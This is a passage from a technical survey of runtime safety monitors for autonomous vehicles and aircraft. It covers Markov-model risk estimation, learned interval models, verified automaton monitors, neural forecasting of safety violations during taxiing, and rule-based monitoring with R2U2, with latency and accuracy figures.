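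Finding those positions usually takes most of the computation. *Real-time recursive risk assessment for autonomous vehicles* (Chia, 2025) presents a method, tested on real roads, that calculates a single risk number from camera images and the vehicle's own control signals. The method first detects objects and divides the scene into regions, which takes at least one forward pass through a vision network per image. A risk estimate that reuses the driving network's detections also shares its errors, so a pedestrian the network misses adds nothing to the estimated risk.

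## An aircraft landing near ground vehicles: estimating risk when the state is hidden

A risk estimate can account for a sensor's errors if the error rate is known. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses the example of an aircraft on final approach while a maintenance vehicle waits to cross the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position, but the reports are sometimes wrong, especially from far away. After each report, the monitor must determine whether the risk of a collision is high enough to abandon the landing.

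This monitor uses all its computation to work out what a sequence of unreliable reports implies, and it runs no neural network of its own. In bad cases, working this out takes far more time and memory than a neural network's forward pass.

### Chance and unknown choices

Each state of the model combines the aircraft's distance (far, medium or close) with the vehicle's position (right, middle or left). A state is dangerous if the aircraft is close and the vehicle is in the middle. Some of the uncertainty comes from random events with known probabilities, such as sensor errors at each distance. The rest comes from choices that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to, such as whether someone has told the driver to wait.

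A Markov decision process describes both. It has a finite set of states, a set of possible actions in each state and, for each action, a probability for every next state. A hidden Markov model is the special case with only one action per state. Here the actions represent the behavior of the outside world, rather than the robot's own choices as is usual in robot planning. The monitor has no access to the actions or the state, only to observations whose probabilities depend on the state.

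A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice. Once it is fixed, only chance remains, and the monitor can hold a belief, which is a list with one probability for each state. Every state s also has a risk r(s), for example the probability of a collision within the next 20 steps, which engineers can compute beforehand. The risk of an observation sequence τ is then

R(τ) = max over schedulers σ of Σ_s P_σ(s | τ) × r(s),

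where P_σ(s | τ) is the probability of being in state s after the observations τ if σ made the choices. Taking the maximum makes the estimate cautious. If the model is right, the true risk cannot be higher.

### One update by hand

Suppose the vehicle is certainly on the right while the aircraft is far away. In the next step, the vehicle either stays there or moves to the middle, with probability 1/2 each. The sensor then reports "middle". At this distance it gives that report with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. The monitor multiplies the probability of each position by the probability of the report:

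right: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
middle: 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

These add up to 13/24. Dividing each by the total gives the new belief, 4/13 (31%) for the right and 9/13 (69%) for the middle. If the collision risk were 2% from the right and 20% from the middle, the overall risk would be 0.31 × 2% + 0.69 × 20%, or about 14.5%.

The next report is "left". The aircraft is now close and the sensor much more accurate, so the probability that the vehicle is in the middle falls to about 0.01%. This figure assumes one particular set of choices. Junges and colleagues show that with a different choice one step earlier, the same three reports give a probability of 2.9%. The monitor cannot observe which choice was made, so it has to keep both beliefs.

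### From one belief to a billion

Tracking takes little computation when chance is the only source of uncertainty. The monitor keeps a single belief and updates it with one pass through the model's transitions. One of the landing models that Junges and colleagues tested has 20,910 states and 114,143 transitions, so an update would take roughly 114,000 multiplications. Tracking also takes little computation when the model has unknown choices but no probabilities. The monitor then keeps the set of states that fit the observations and reports the highest risk among them.

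With both, every belief can branch at every step. If ten states are possible and each has two actions, one belief can become 2^10, or 1,024, beliefs after a single observation.

Many of these beliefs are redundant. A belief is a point in a space with one coordinate per state, and its risk is a weighted sum of those coordinates. A mixture of beliefs can therefore never be riskier than the riskiest belief in it, even after later updates. The monitor only needs to keep the vertices of the beliefs' convex hull, which are the corners of the region the beliefs occupy.

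The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues prove this with a model of 2n + 1 states, made up of a start state and n pairs, each with a "high" and a "low" member. The model first moves to a random pair, each with probability 1/n, and an unseen choice within that pair then decides between high and low. Every state produces the same observation, so the resulting belief puts probability 1/n on one member of every pair. Since the choices in different pairs are independent, there are 2^n possible beliefs, and each is a corner because it is not a mixture of the others.

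Three pairs give 7 states and 8 beliefs, while 30 pairs give 61 states and more than a billion beliefs. Storing the non-zero probabilities in those beliefs, at eight bytes per probability, would take about 258 gigabytes. There might be a more compact way to represent the whole set, but Junges and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could update it efficiently.

### Why discarding beliefs is unsafe

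A monitor that keeps only the beliefs that are riskiest now can underestimate the risk later, because a belief with a low risk now can become the riskiest one. In an extended version of the same model, later observations move a pair's probability to a dangerous state if the earlier choice was, say, high, and to a safe state if it was low. For any of the 2^n beliefs, some sequence of observations raises its risk to 100%. If the monitor has discarded that belief, the riskiest remaining belief differs from it in one pair, and the estimate is too low by 1/n.

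That error is serious with three pairs, where the monitor would report 67%, but small with 30, where it would report 97%. Losing one belief in a billion may do little harm, but a monitor with limited memory would have to drop nearly all of them. If it kept only the all-high and all-low beliefs, it could report 50% when the correct answer was 100%.

Rounding small probabilities down to zero is worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the driver is ignoring instructions, and the next observation is 1,000 times as likely from such a driver as from an obedient one. The update raises the 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 91%. A monitor that had rounded the 1% to zero would still have zero, because the update multiplies the old probability. In an example from Junges and colleagues, removing a probability of 1/4 makes the next observation appear impossible, so the monitor can no longer assign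 probabilities to the states. They conclude that such pruning puts no limit on the difference between the computed risk and the actual risk.

### Unrolling the observed sequence

The alternative is to keep the observations instead of the beliefs, and to solve for the worst case afresh after each new one. The monitor builds an unrolled model in three steps:

1. It makes a copy of every state for every time step, with transitions from each copy to the copies at the next step.
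2. Where a copy disagrees with what the sensor reported at that time, it redirects the transitions to the start. This has the same effect as simulating many runs and starting again whenever one contradicts the evidence.
3. From each state s at the last step, it adds a transition to "accident" with probability r(s), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise to "safe".

The risk of the sequence, before undoing the scaling, is the highest achievable probability of reaching "accident". A standard linear program can find it in polynomial time. For the 30 pairs and three observations, the unrolled model has at most a few hundred states.

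The method avoids the explosion because it uses the risks while making the choices, so it needs only one best choice for each state at each time step. Filtering, which tracks beliefs forward, keeps every combination of choices in case it matters later.

Junges and colleagues prove that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems gain little from parallel processing, so a GPU may help less here than with a neural network.

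The drawback is that the monitor has to store the whole sequence, so memory grows at least in proportion to its length. An aircraft takes about 77 seconds to cross the landing cone described earlier, which at ten reports per second would make 770 observations. A full copy of the model's 20,910 states for each observation would come to 16 million states. In practice the observations rule out most states, and the unrolled version of that model had 1,075 on average after 500 observations. The monitor in a car that drives all day would still need to discard old observations, but starting from a recent one requires a belief about the state at that moment, which is hard to track.

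### Which sequences finished within a second

Junges and colleagues simulated 50 observation sequences for every model. They gave each monitor one second per observation on a single core of a MacBook Pro and dropped a sequence once the monitor exceeded the limit. They tried solving the unrolled model with exact policy iteration, which computes with exact numbers, and with optimistic value iteration, which improves an approximate answer until it is close enough.

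AIRPORT-A and AIRPORT-B are detailed versions of the landing example. In REFUEL-B, a robot has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. In the two EVADE models, one robot has to avoid another. Each cell below shows how many of 50 sequences were still within the limit after 100 and after 500 observations.

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling, exact | Unrolling, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
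| AIRPORT-A | 20,910 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| AIRPORT-B, smaller | 20,232 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| AIRPORT-B, larger | 41,820 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 11 | 50 / 50 |
| REFUEL-B | 90,145 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 46 | 50 / 50 |
| EVADE-I | 377,101 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 45 | 47 / 43 |
| EVADE-V, smaller | 1,001 | 26 / 25 | 50 / 50 | 48 / 47 |
| EVADE-V, larger | 2,161 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 49 | 36 / 35 |

The amount of computation filtering needs depends on how many states remain possible after the observations, and the model's total number of states predicts it poorly. Filtering handled every sequence from a model with 377,101 states but almost completely failed on one with 2,161. In EVADE-I, the monitor observes everything except the other robot's intended direction, so at most four states remained possible. In EVADE-V, it observes the other robot only at close range. When filtering ran out of time there,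 more than five states were possible, which is surprisingly few to cause a timeout.

AIRPORT-B differs from AIRPORT-A in its sensor, which switches at random between two internal states that the monitor cannot observe. This change reduced the number of sequences that filtering finished from 50 to zero. Without removing redundant beliefs, filtering finished no sequences even on AIRPORT-A, where the reduced set contained an average of only 4.5 beliefs after 100 observations.

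The one-second limit is generous. It is 20 times the delivery robot's control period, and an aircraft at 70 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time. But the approximate solver was usually much faster than the limit. On the larger AIRPORT-B, it took 0.9 seconds for 500 observations, or about 2 milliseconds each. The exact solver took 7.6 seconds for the first 100, or 76 milliseconds each. Its average time over later observations is misleadingly low because the published averages leave out the sequences that had already failed.

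The approximate solver can become very slow when the observed sequence is improbable, because the unrolled model then returns to its start many times before a run fits the evidence. On the larger EVADE-V, it failed on 14 of the 50 sequences within 100 observations, while the exact solver failed on none. Improbable observations are also the most likely to accompany a real emergency. A designer could run both solvers in parallel and use whichever answer came first, but this would require a second processor core.

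### Learning the probabilities as intervals

So far, somebody has had to write down the model's probabilities. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn them from simulation instead. The true state is available at every step of a simulation, so the learner can count how often one state follows another. A plain hidden Markov model uses these frequencies directly, so if a simulated vehicle passed through some state only three times and never crashed, the model gives a crash from that state zero probability.

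An interval hidden Markov model stores a lower and an upper bound for each transition. The learner starts with a very wide interval, say 0.1 to 0.9, and a strength n, which is the number of observations that the starting interval counts for. Suppose the state then occurs N times in the simulated runs, and k of those times the transition in question follows. If the new frequencies fit the old intervals, the bounds become

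new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N).

With n = 10, N = 30 and k = 6, the lower bound becomes (1 + 6) / 40 = 0.175 and the upper bound becomes (9 + 6) / 40 = 0.375. If the frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the learner uses a smaller n so the new data counts for more. States that the simulator rarely visits keep wide intervals.

The monitor considers every hidden Markov model that fits within the intervals and reports the highest risk among them. In a small example from Skurka and colleagues, a system moves from its first state to a safe state with probability 0.7 to 0.9, or to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and the sensor cannot distinguish the two. After one step, the monitor therefore reports a risk of 0.3, while a plain model with a learned probability of 0.2 for the unsafe state would give 0.2.

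Choosing a probability within an interval is mathematically the same as an unknown choice in a Markov decision process. The interval model therefore combines chance and choice, even if the system involves only chance. The monitor uses unrolling to keep the computation polynomial.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the estimate is never too low as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals, and that the intervals converge on the true values with unlimited data. Neither result guarantees that an interval contains the true value after a finite number of runs. The update rule gives some reason to doubt that it will, because the width of an interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in a frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. If 3,000 visits arrived in one batch and 600 led to the transition, the interval above would run from 0.1997 to 0.2023. Its width would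 be 0.0027, but the standard error of the frequency is 0.0073, so the true value could easily lie outside. The intervals are widest for states with little data, where caution matters most, but they are not confidence intervals.

The learner also runs a refinement loop. For a set of test sequences, it computes the highest and lowest risk that the intervals allow. Where the two are far apart, it runs more simulations from the states that fit those observations. It stops when the average gap falls below a set limit. In one test, the loop produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but it made little difference on a small landing model. The loop requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so recordings of real traffic are not enough.

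### Accuracy against latency

Skurka and colleagues compared the two kinds of Markov model with two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from observations without representing hidden states. One was a simple regression that multiplies the observations by learned weights. The other, from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021), uses a neural network to predict violations from noisy observations. It measures how far to trust each prediction using a calibration set, much like the one for the emergency-braking monitors. One version works directly on the observations, and another estimates the state first.

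The published times are for the larger EVADE-V model, with sequences of 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps. The neural monitor ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and the others on a server's CPU. The last column covers the benchmarks in general and compares each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities but still makes some mistakes because the state is hidden.

| Monitor | Time per estimate (ms) | Learning time (s) | Missed dangers and false alarms |
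|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hidden Markov model | 1.8 | about 9 | More missed dangers than the ideal at many alarm thresholds, usually by a little |
| Interval hidden Markov model | 20 | about 110, or 220 without refinement | Fewer missed dangers than the ideal, with a false-alarm rate close to it |
| Regression | 0.003 | about 10 | Neither rate follows the ideal closely |
| Conformal neural monitor | 1.6 | about 345 | Poor accuracy |

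The interval model takes 11 times as long as the plain one and nearly 7,000 times as long as the regression. It would use 40% of a processor core's time in a 50-millisecond control period. Much of this time may be avoidable, since Skurka and colleagues did not try to optimise for speed. The plain model has only 8,667 transitions, and going through them once should take well under a millisecond.

The extra time seems to improve safety. On the smaller EVADE-V, the plain model underestimated the risk of almost half the sequences, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. The plain model's errors were mostly small. To show that they can be large, the team built a test model with 15 sections that simulated runs hardly ever reach. The plain model rated some highly dangerous sequences there as nearly safe, because it had learned the probabilities in those sections from a handful of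 visits. The interval model had wide intervals there and rated the same sequences as dangerous.

The regression takes 3 microseconds, but its errors in these tests were unacceptable. When the team withheld some of the state variables in a model based on snakes and ladders, the regression missed far more dangers than either the interval model or the ideal monitor. Even the interval model sometimes missed more than the ideal monitor.

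The neural monitor performed poorly in this comparison, although Cairoli and colleagues reported very accurate predictions in their own tests. Skurka and colleagues attribute the poor performance to a design meant for systems without randomness, in which the current state fully determines whether a violation follows. The Markov models also had an advantage. All methods had the same amount of simulation data, but the designers gave the Markov models a list of the system's states and the transitions that physics allows. The results therefore favour using a Markov model when engineers can supply such a list, but they do not show that neural networks are generally unsuitable for estimating risk.

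None of the methods worked well on detailed landing models. They did not finish within the 12-hour limit on the largest, a version of AIRPORT-B with 21,520 states and 152,170 transitions. The team got results for a simplified version of that model and for a 10,760-state version of AIRPORT-A, but every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal. They suspect that the refinement loop stopped too early and that collisions were too rare in the simulated runs. In 2021, unrolling took a few milliseconds per observation on a landing model with 41,820 states, but the researchers had supplied the model's probabilities rather than learning them. For a system of this size, learning the model is currently a bigger obstacle than using it.

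### Small monitors verified before deployment

Another approach does all the probability calculations before deployment, so the vehicle runs only a very simple program. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) use finite automata as monitors. Each automaton has a fixed number of states, some of which mean "alarm", and after each observation it looks up its next state in a stored table.

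Their introductory example is a car on a partly icy road whose sensor cannot distinguish ice from having slid off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the chance that the car is off the road is 10%. From an icy stretch, it has a 25% chance of sliding off, a 25% chance of staying on ice and a 50% chance of reaching a dry stretch. If the next reading is "icy" again, a dry road is impossible. The probability of being off the road is then

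(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.325 / 0.55 = 59%.

With an alarm threshold of 25%, a monitor for sequences of up to three readings can raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row. It gives the same verdicts as the full calculation without storing any probabilities.

For larger systems, a learning algorithm builds the automaton using two kinds of query. The first checks whether a particular observation sequence should trigger an alarm, which a program answers by computing the exact risk. Once the algorithm has a complete automaton, it uses the second kind to check whether the automaton is correct. Another program then searches for a sequence on which the automaton misses a danger or raises a false alarm, and returns any it finds to the learning algorithm. The process ends when the search proves that no such sequence exists.

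At run time, the monitor does one table lookup per observation. The largest landing monitor in the published selection of results has 394 internal states and distinguishes 32 observations, so its table has 12,608 entries and would fit in about 25 kilobytes. Van der Maas and Junges do not report run-time latencies, but a lookup in a table of that size normally takes nanoseconds, compared with 20 milliseconds for the interval model.

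Verification takes the most computation. The search has to find one observation sequence that is dangerous across all the hidden states that could have produced it, so it cannot deal with each state separately. The problem is coNP-complete. An error is quick to confirm once found, but every known method for proving there are no errors can take exponential time. For the 394-state monitor, ruling out missed dangers took 1,257 seconds and ruling out false alarms took 470. The two checks covered about 10^13 possible sequences, far too many to test one by one.

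Checking time depends heavily on the length of the sequences. For the icy road example, which has a three-state model and a two-state monitor, checking for false alarms took at most a second for sequences of up to 10 observations and 1,246 seconds for sequences of up to 25. The landing monitor's guarantee covers only the first 10 observations, which at ten reports per second is the first second of a 77-second approach.

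Testing a learned monitor on random sequences is less reliable than proving it correct. When van der Maas and Junges replaced the verification with up to 100,000 random tests, the learned monitors missed dangers in 6 of 38 benchmarks. In an earlier paper, *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, Junges, Seshia and Torfah learned monitors from Markov decision processes, which allow unknown choices as well as chance. They relied on random testing, so their monitors have weaker guarantees.

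Small monitors trained without any model can also raise too many alarms. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) trained decision trees to predict whether a simulated car would hit a parked one. The trees take only a few comparisons to evaluate, and they prevented nearly all collisions in simple scenarios. In more complex scenarios they overfitted, learning accidental details of the training runs, and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent.

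Requiring an exact threshold adds to the computation needed for verification. If engineers accept either verdict for risks between 10% and 35%, instead of requiring an alarm at exactly 30%, the automata become two to five times smaller and are often faster to learn. The proof still applies only to the hidden Markov model and its exact probabilities. If those came from simulation, as they would for most real aircraft and vehicles, any errors in them would carry over to the verified monitor.

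## A taxiing aircraft: forecasting a safety violation seconds ahead

A Markov monitor can calculate risk only after engineers have listed the system's states and transitions. Often they have only recordings of past runs and a learned component bought from another company. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) uses such recordings to train a second network that forecasts how close the system will come to violating a safety requirement in the next few seconds.

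The main example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. A camera sends images to TinyTaxiNet, a small open-source network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer towards the centreline, and the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of it. In many runs, TinyTaxiNet's estimates are instead relative to an imaginary parallel line more than 5 metres from the centreline, so the controller steers the aircraft along that line.

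### The safety metric and its forecast

A safety metric is a number that shows how close the system is to violating a requirement. Here it is

y = |d| − 5,

where d is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline in metres. At 3.8 metres, y is −1.2, and a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor calculates d from satellite navigation. It could not rely on TinyTaxiNet's own estimate, which would be close to zero for an aircraft on the imaginary line.

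The monitor receives the recent values of y, TinyTaxiNet's recent outputs, and the run's time of day, cloud cover, and starting position and heading. It uses these to forecast y for each second up to the horizon. It needs no access to TinyTaxiNet's weights, activations or training data, which suppliers often keep private. It learns from the behaviour of the whole aircraft, so it can learn which of the network's errors the controller corrects and which take the aircraft off the runway. However, a new version of the network could change this behaviour, and the team would probably have to repeat the simulations and retrain the monitor.

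The aircraft may drift further than a single best guess for y would suggest, so the monitor forecasts several quantiles. The true value should exceed the 0.5 quantile, or median, half the time and the 0.995 quantile only once in 200 times. Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the centreline and the median forecasts for the next three seconds are −1.0, −0.7 and −0.4. A monitor that uses the median raises no alarm. If the 0.995 quantiles are −0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, a monitor that uses those raises an alarm, because the highest is above zero.

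A network can learn a quantile q from a lopsided penalty for errors. If the true value is y and the forecast is ŷ, the penalty is

q × (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low, and
(1 − q) × (ŷ − y) when it is too high.

For q = 0.995, the training loss is 0.995 for a forecast 1 metre too low and 0.005 for one 1 metre too high, so training raises the forecast until it is rarely too low. The learned quantiles are not guaranteed to be correct for new runs. Even if they are correct, each applies to a single second, so the chance that the aircraft exceeds at least one of its 0.995 forecasts could be as high as 1.5% over 3 seconds and 6% over 12 seconds.

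### One step at a time or the whole horizon at once

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks. DeepAR forecasts one second at a time, treating each forecast as observed data when it forecasts the next second. The other three forecast the whole horizon at once. Seq2Seq and MQCNN summarise the past with convolutional layers, which detect short patterns in the data. The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses attention, which weighs the relevance of every moment in the history.

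The team tried horizons of 3 and 12 seconds, with a lookback (the length of history the network receives) of one, three or nine times the horizon. On an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU, the three one-shot networks took about 2 milliseconds on average at every setting. DeepAR's latency grew in proportion to the horizon and rose with the lookback. At a 12-second horizon, DeepAR took 10 milliseconds with a threefold lookback and far longer with a ninefold one.

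DeepAR does little arithmetic. With the settings the team chose for the 5-metre requirement, one step through its three layers takes roughly 29,000 multiply-adds, which a V100 can finish in well under a microsecond. The delay comes from running the steps in sequence. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the V100's thousands of parallel processing units are of little use. A 12-second horizon and a lookback three times as long require 36 + 12 = 48 consecutive steps, each taking about 0.2 milliseconds. At that rate, the 120 steps of the longest setting would take about 25 milliseconds.

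The transformer's latency is constant, but its computation grows with the window, because attention compares pairs of moments and the number of pairs grows with the square of the window's length. The shortest window, history and horizon together, was 6 seconds and the longest was 120, so the number of pairs can grow about 400-fold. The V100 has enough parallel capacity to do the extra computation without adding latency, but a small embedded processor may not.

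The transformer itself takes up about 175 megabytes of memory, more than any of the other three, and its peak use during a forecast grew to 700 megabytes at the longest setting. Sharifi and colleagues note that this peak is 17.5% of the memory of a small Jetson Nano board. The 175 megabytes exclude the machine-learning libraries, which a real aircraft computer would also have to load.

### Is 2 milliseconds fast enough?

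Sharifi and colleagues argue that a monitor is useful only if it produces a result before the controller's next command. For comparison, they cite the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a race for driverless cars, which allows 10 milliseconds for a planning and control cycle, and vision systems for aircraft and drones that take 12, 13 and 16 milliseconds per cycle. The one-shot networks use a fifth of the 10-millisecond cycle. DeepAR uses all of it at a 12-second horizon with a threefold lookback, and the team concludes that its latency could make it impractical for long horizons.

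That conclusion is too strict for this aircraft. The recordings contain one value per second, so a forecast every 10 milliseconds would use practically the same data 100 times. DeepAR takes 10 milliseconds, which is 1% of the interval between new values, and an alarm 12 seconds before a violation is almost as useful if it arrives one control period late. DeepAR was also the most accurate of the four at the 12-second horizon, even though its design cannot use TinyTaxiNet's outputs, so the aircraft's recent path may be more informative than the network's estimates that far ahead.

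The one-second interval between readings takes up far more of the available time than the computation does. The team chose the 3-second horizon because a person needs at least 3 seconds to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour. If a violation first appears in the forecast 3 seconds ahead, the person takes control just as it happens, too late to steer back. Drift that begins just after a reading also goes unnoticed for up to a second. A human driver would therefore need a longer horizon, though an automatic fallback could react faster.

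### Missed violations and false alarms

The data came from 1,996 simulated runs of about 200 seconds each. The team trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the last fifth. At every second of the test part, they checked whether the monitor predicted a violation within the next 3 seconds and whether one occurred. They also tested the networks on 175 recordings of Dave-2, which steers a simulated car from camera images. Those recordings averaged 17.5 seconds. The table gives average counts over 30 training runs.

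| Requirement and forecaster | Missed, 0.5 quantile | False alarms, 0.5 | Missed, 0.995 quantile | False alarms, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 metres, Seq2Seq | 2,063 | 1,073 | 1,670 | 1,643 |
| Within 5 metres, MQCNN | 2,128 | 733 | 1,038 | 2,225 |
| Within 5 metres, DeepAR | 2,237 | 3,311 | 10 | 19,859 |
| Within 5 metres, transformer | 729 | 348 | 17 | 4,026 |
| Heading within 5 degrees, transformer | 867 | 345 | 154 | 4,809 |
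| Car within 5 metres of lane centre, transformer | 56 | 13 | 2 | 97 |

Using the 0.995 quantile instead of the median requires no extra computation, because the network produces both. For the 5-metre requirement, the transformer then catches 712 more violations but raises 3,678 more false alarms, or about five for each additional violation caught. DeepAR misses even fewer violations but raises nearly five times as many false alarms as the transformer.

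The team's summary score, F3, gives much more weight to missed violations than to false alarms, but models that miss very different numbers of violations can still score about the same. At the 0.995 quantile, Seq2Seq scores 0.966 and DeepAR 0.961, although Seq2Seq misses 1,670 violations and DeepAR 10. The scores are close because the test contains so many violations. The transformer's 729 misses at the median were only 1.5% of the total, which implies about 49,000 seconds with a violation ahead.

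This total also suggests that the 5-metre test was easy. About 52% of runs, or 1,038, had a violation in the test part, so each of those runs contributed about 47 of these seconds, although the last fifth of a 200-second run lasts only about 40 seconds. So in most of these cases the aircraft was probably already following the imaginary line, and the monitor only had to predict that it would stay there. A rule that assumes the aircraft will keep its present distance might have done nearly as well, but the study does not include one.

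Heading violations are a better test of forecasting because they are brief, totaling about five seconds per affected run. The transformer caught only 62% of them at the median. At the 0.995 quantile it caught 93%, but 69% of its alarms were false. False alarms on a runway can cause an emergency stop or a delayed flight, so a system using this setting would need to check that an alarm persists before stopping the aircraft.

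Forecasts were generally less accurate at longer horizons. DeepAR's best result at 12 seconds was worse than the transformer's at 3 seconds. A longer lookback made little difference to forecasts of the distance from the centreline, but 3 seconds of history was too short to forecast heading. Sharifi and colleagues recommend the transformer with a 3-second horizon and a lookback nine times as long, or 27 seconds. At a 12-second horizon, the same ratio would require 108 seconds of history, more than half of an average run.

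*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that replaces learned quantiles with a miss rate the user chooses. The monitor predicts a future state of the aircraft and measures how far it is from states recorded in unsafe flights. It converts the distance into a p-value, much as the emergency-braking monitors did, but compares against unsafe examples instead of ordinary ones. A high p-value means that the predicted state resembles the unsafe ones, and the monitor alerts the pilot when the p-value exceeds the chosen miss rate. The tests used 50 unsafe runs. If each supplies one calibration score, the smallest miss rate the method can support is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Reaching 0.5%, to match the 0.995 quantile, would take at least 199 unsafe runs, which would be expensive to collect in flight but not in simulation.

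### The design-time cost

The whole study took more than 7,500 GPU hours over 42 days, or about seven GPUs running continuously. Much of this time went into comparing monitors. The team tuned four networks for three requirements, trained each configuration five times during tuning, and trained the best ones 30 times to measure how much the results varied. The settings listed for the transformer alone allow 486 combinations. A company that had already chosen a network and its settings would need a small fraction of this time, but would still have to produce the data. If the simulator runs in real time, 1,996 runs of 200 seconds take 111 hours.

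The size of the simulated dataset affects the monitor's quality more than its latency. For the car, the team had less than 1% as much data as for the aircraft and could test only a 3-second horizon with 3 seconds of history. More simulation would also help for afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud, when the transformer's F3 score for the 5-metre requirement was lowest, at 0.952.

### Averages from a data-centre GPU

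The main weakness of the latency results is that they are averages from a V100, a much larger processor than a small aircraft would carry. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that an embedded GPU could be slower, and suggest speeding up the network by storing its numbers with less precision. A computer 100 times slower would still produce a forecast in 0.2 seconds, which is easily fast enough for taxiing, but anything more than five times slower would miss the racing car's 10-millisecond limit.

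The study also gives no figures for the slowest forecasts. By contrast, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) sets an acceptance test for networks on a Jetson board. For a device running 10 times per second, the test requires a 99th-percentile latency of at most 100 milliseconds. That is stricter than a limit on average latency, but it still allows one late result in every 100, or one every 10 seconds.

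Newer work fills only part of this gap. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) measures the running time of a safety filter for adaptive cruise control over 27,000 steps on an ordinary CPU. The controller and filter together took 1.99 milliseconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 2.78 milliseconds. The paper limits these results to the test computer and makes no claim about a vehicle's hardware.

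The most relevant vehicle test uses rules instead of a neural forecaster. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks 60 rules about behaviour over time, some of them with probabilities, on a real autonomous vehicle. The monitor ran 85 times per second on $55 hardware and took 9.57 milliseconds on average, or 81% of each 11.8-millisecond cycle. It met every deadline in 612,000 consecutive cycles, or two hours of driving. This is much stronger evidence than an average from a data centre, but two hours without a late verdict is still compatible with a rate of up to one every 40 minutes (at 95% confidence, if the cycles are independent).

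### SYSAI and R2U2: learning before deployment, rules on board

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu took a different approach to the same kind of taxiing system by combining two programs. SYSAI learns before deployment where the system is safe, and R2U2 checks rules based on those results while the aircraft moves. The onboard monitor does not have to run a neural network.

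SYSAI starts with a few simulated runs, each with a different starting position, heading or time of day, and records the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline in each. It then fits a statistical model that divides the possible conditions into regions and uses a simple formula in each region. SYSAI uses this model to choose the next run, favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe to make good use of the simulation time. Each run takes about 3 minutes because the simulator works in real time, so 1,000 runs would take 50 hours.

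The results become thresholds and shapes that R2U2 can check quickly. For example, SYSAI mapped the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12.2 metres) of the centreline. R2U2 can approximate that region with an ellipse, which takes only a few multiplications and one comparison to check. SYSAI also found that the network became unreliable in the afternoon. Its training images were taken at 9:00, and by 15:00 the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) turns this finding into a rule that allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

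Dirt on the camera lens needs a more detailed rule, so that the aircraft doesn't stop for every insect that lands there. SYSAI simulated a dark patch at different places in the image and found that most patches did little harm, but those near the horizon or the front wheel could make the system fail. At run time, a conventional program locates any obstruction, compares it with SYSAI's map of these results and calculates a risk value. R2U2 then checks whether the risk persists.

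The fallback can be another neural network. He and Schumann had two networks for the same task, one better overall and the other less sensitive to dirt. When an obstruction appears in an area critical to the first network, R2U2 switches to the second. If neither is suitable, a conventional fallback takes over. Another rule limits how often the system may switch, to keep it from switching back and forth repeatedly.

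### How a rule over time works

He and Schumann list 28 rules. Some are simple limits, such as a maximum heading error. Others are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how long or in what order things happen. One of these prohibits the aircraft from being near the right edge of the runway and pointing further right for 10 consecutive seconds. In this study, R2U2 receives new readings once per second, and a program can check this rule each time with two comparisons and a counter. The counter goes up by one when both conditions hold, returns to zero when either fails, and triggers an alarm at 10. A 20-second limit would require no more computation.

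Rules about the future are harder to monitor because they can't always be decided right away. For example, the rule "The aircraft will reach the end of the runway within 5 minutes" may stay undecided for minutes. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to handle such rules. The first, common in software, keeps a table with a column for each operator in the rule, such as "and" or "always", and a row for each time step that may still be undecided. If a rule has F operators and needs H time steps to settle, the table has H × F cells, and a new reading can require updating every cell.

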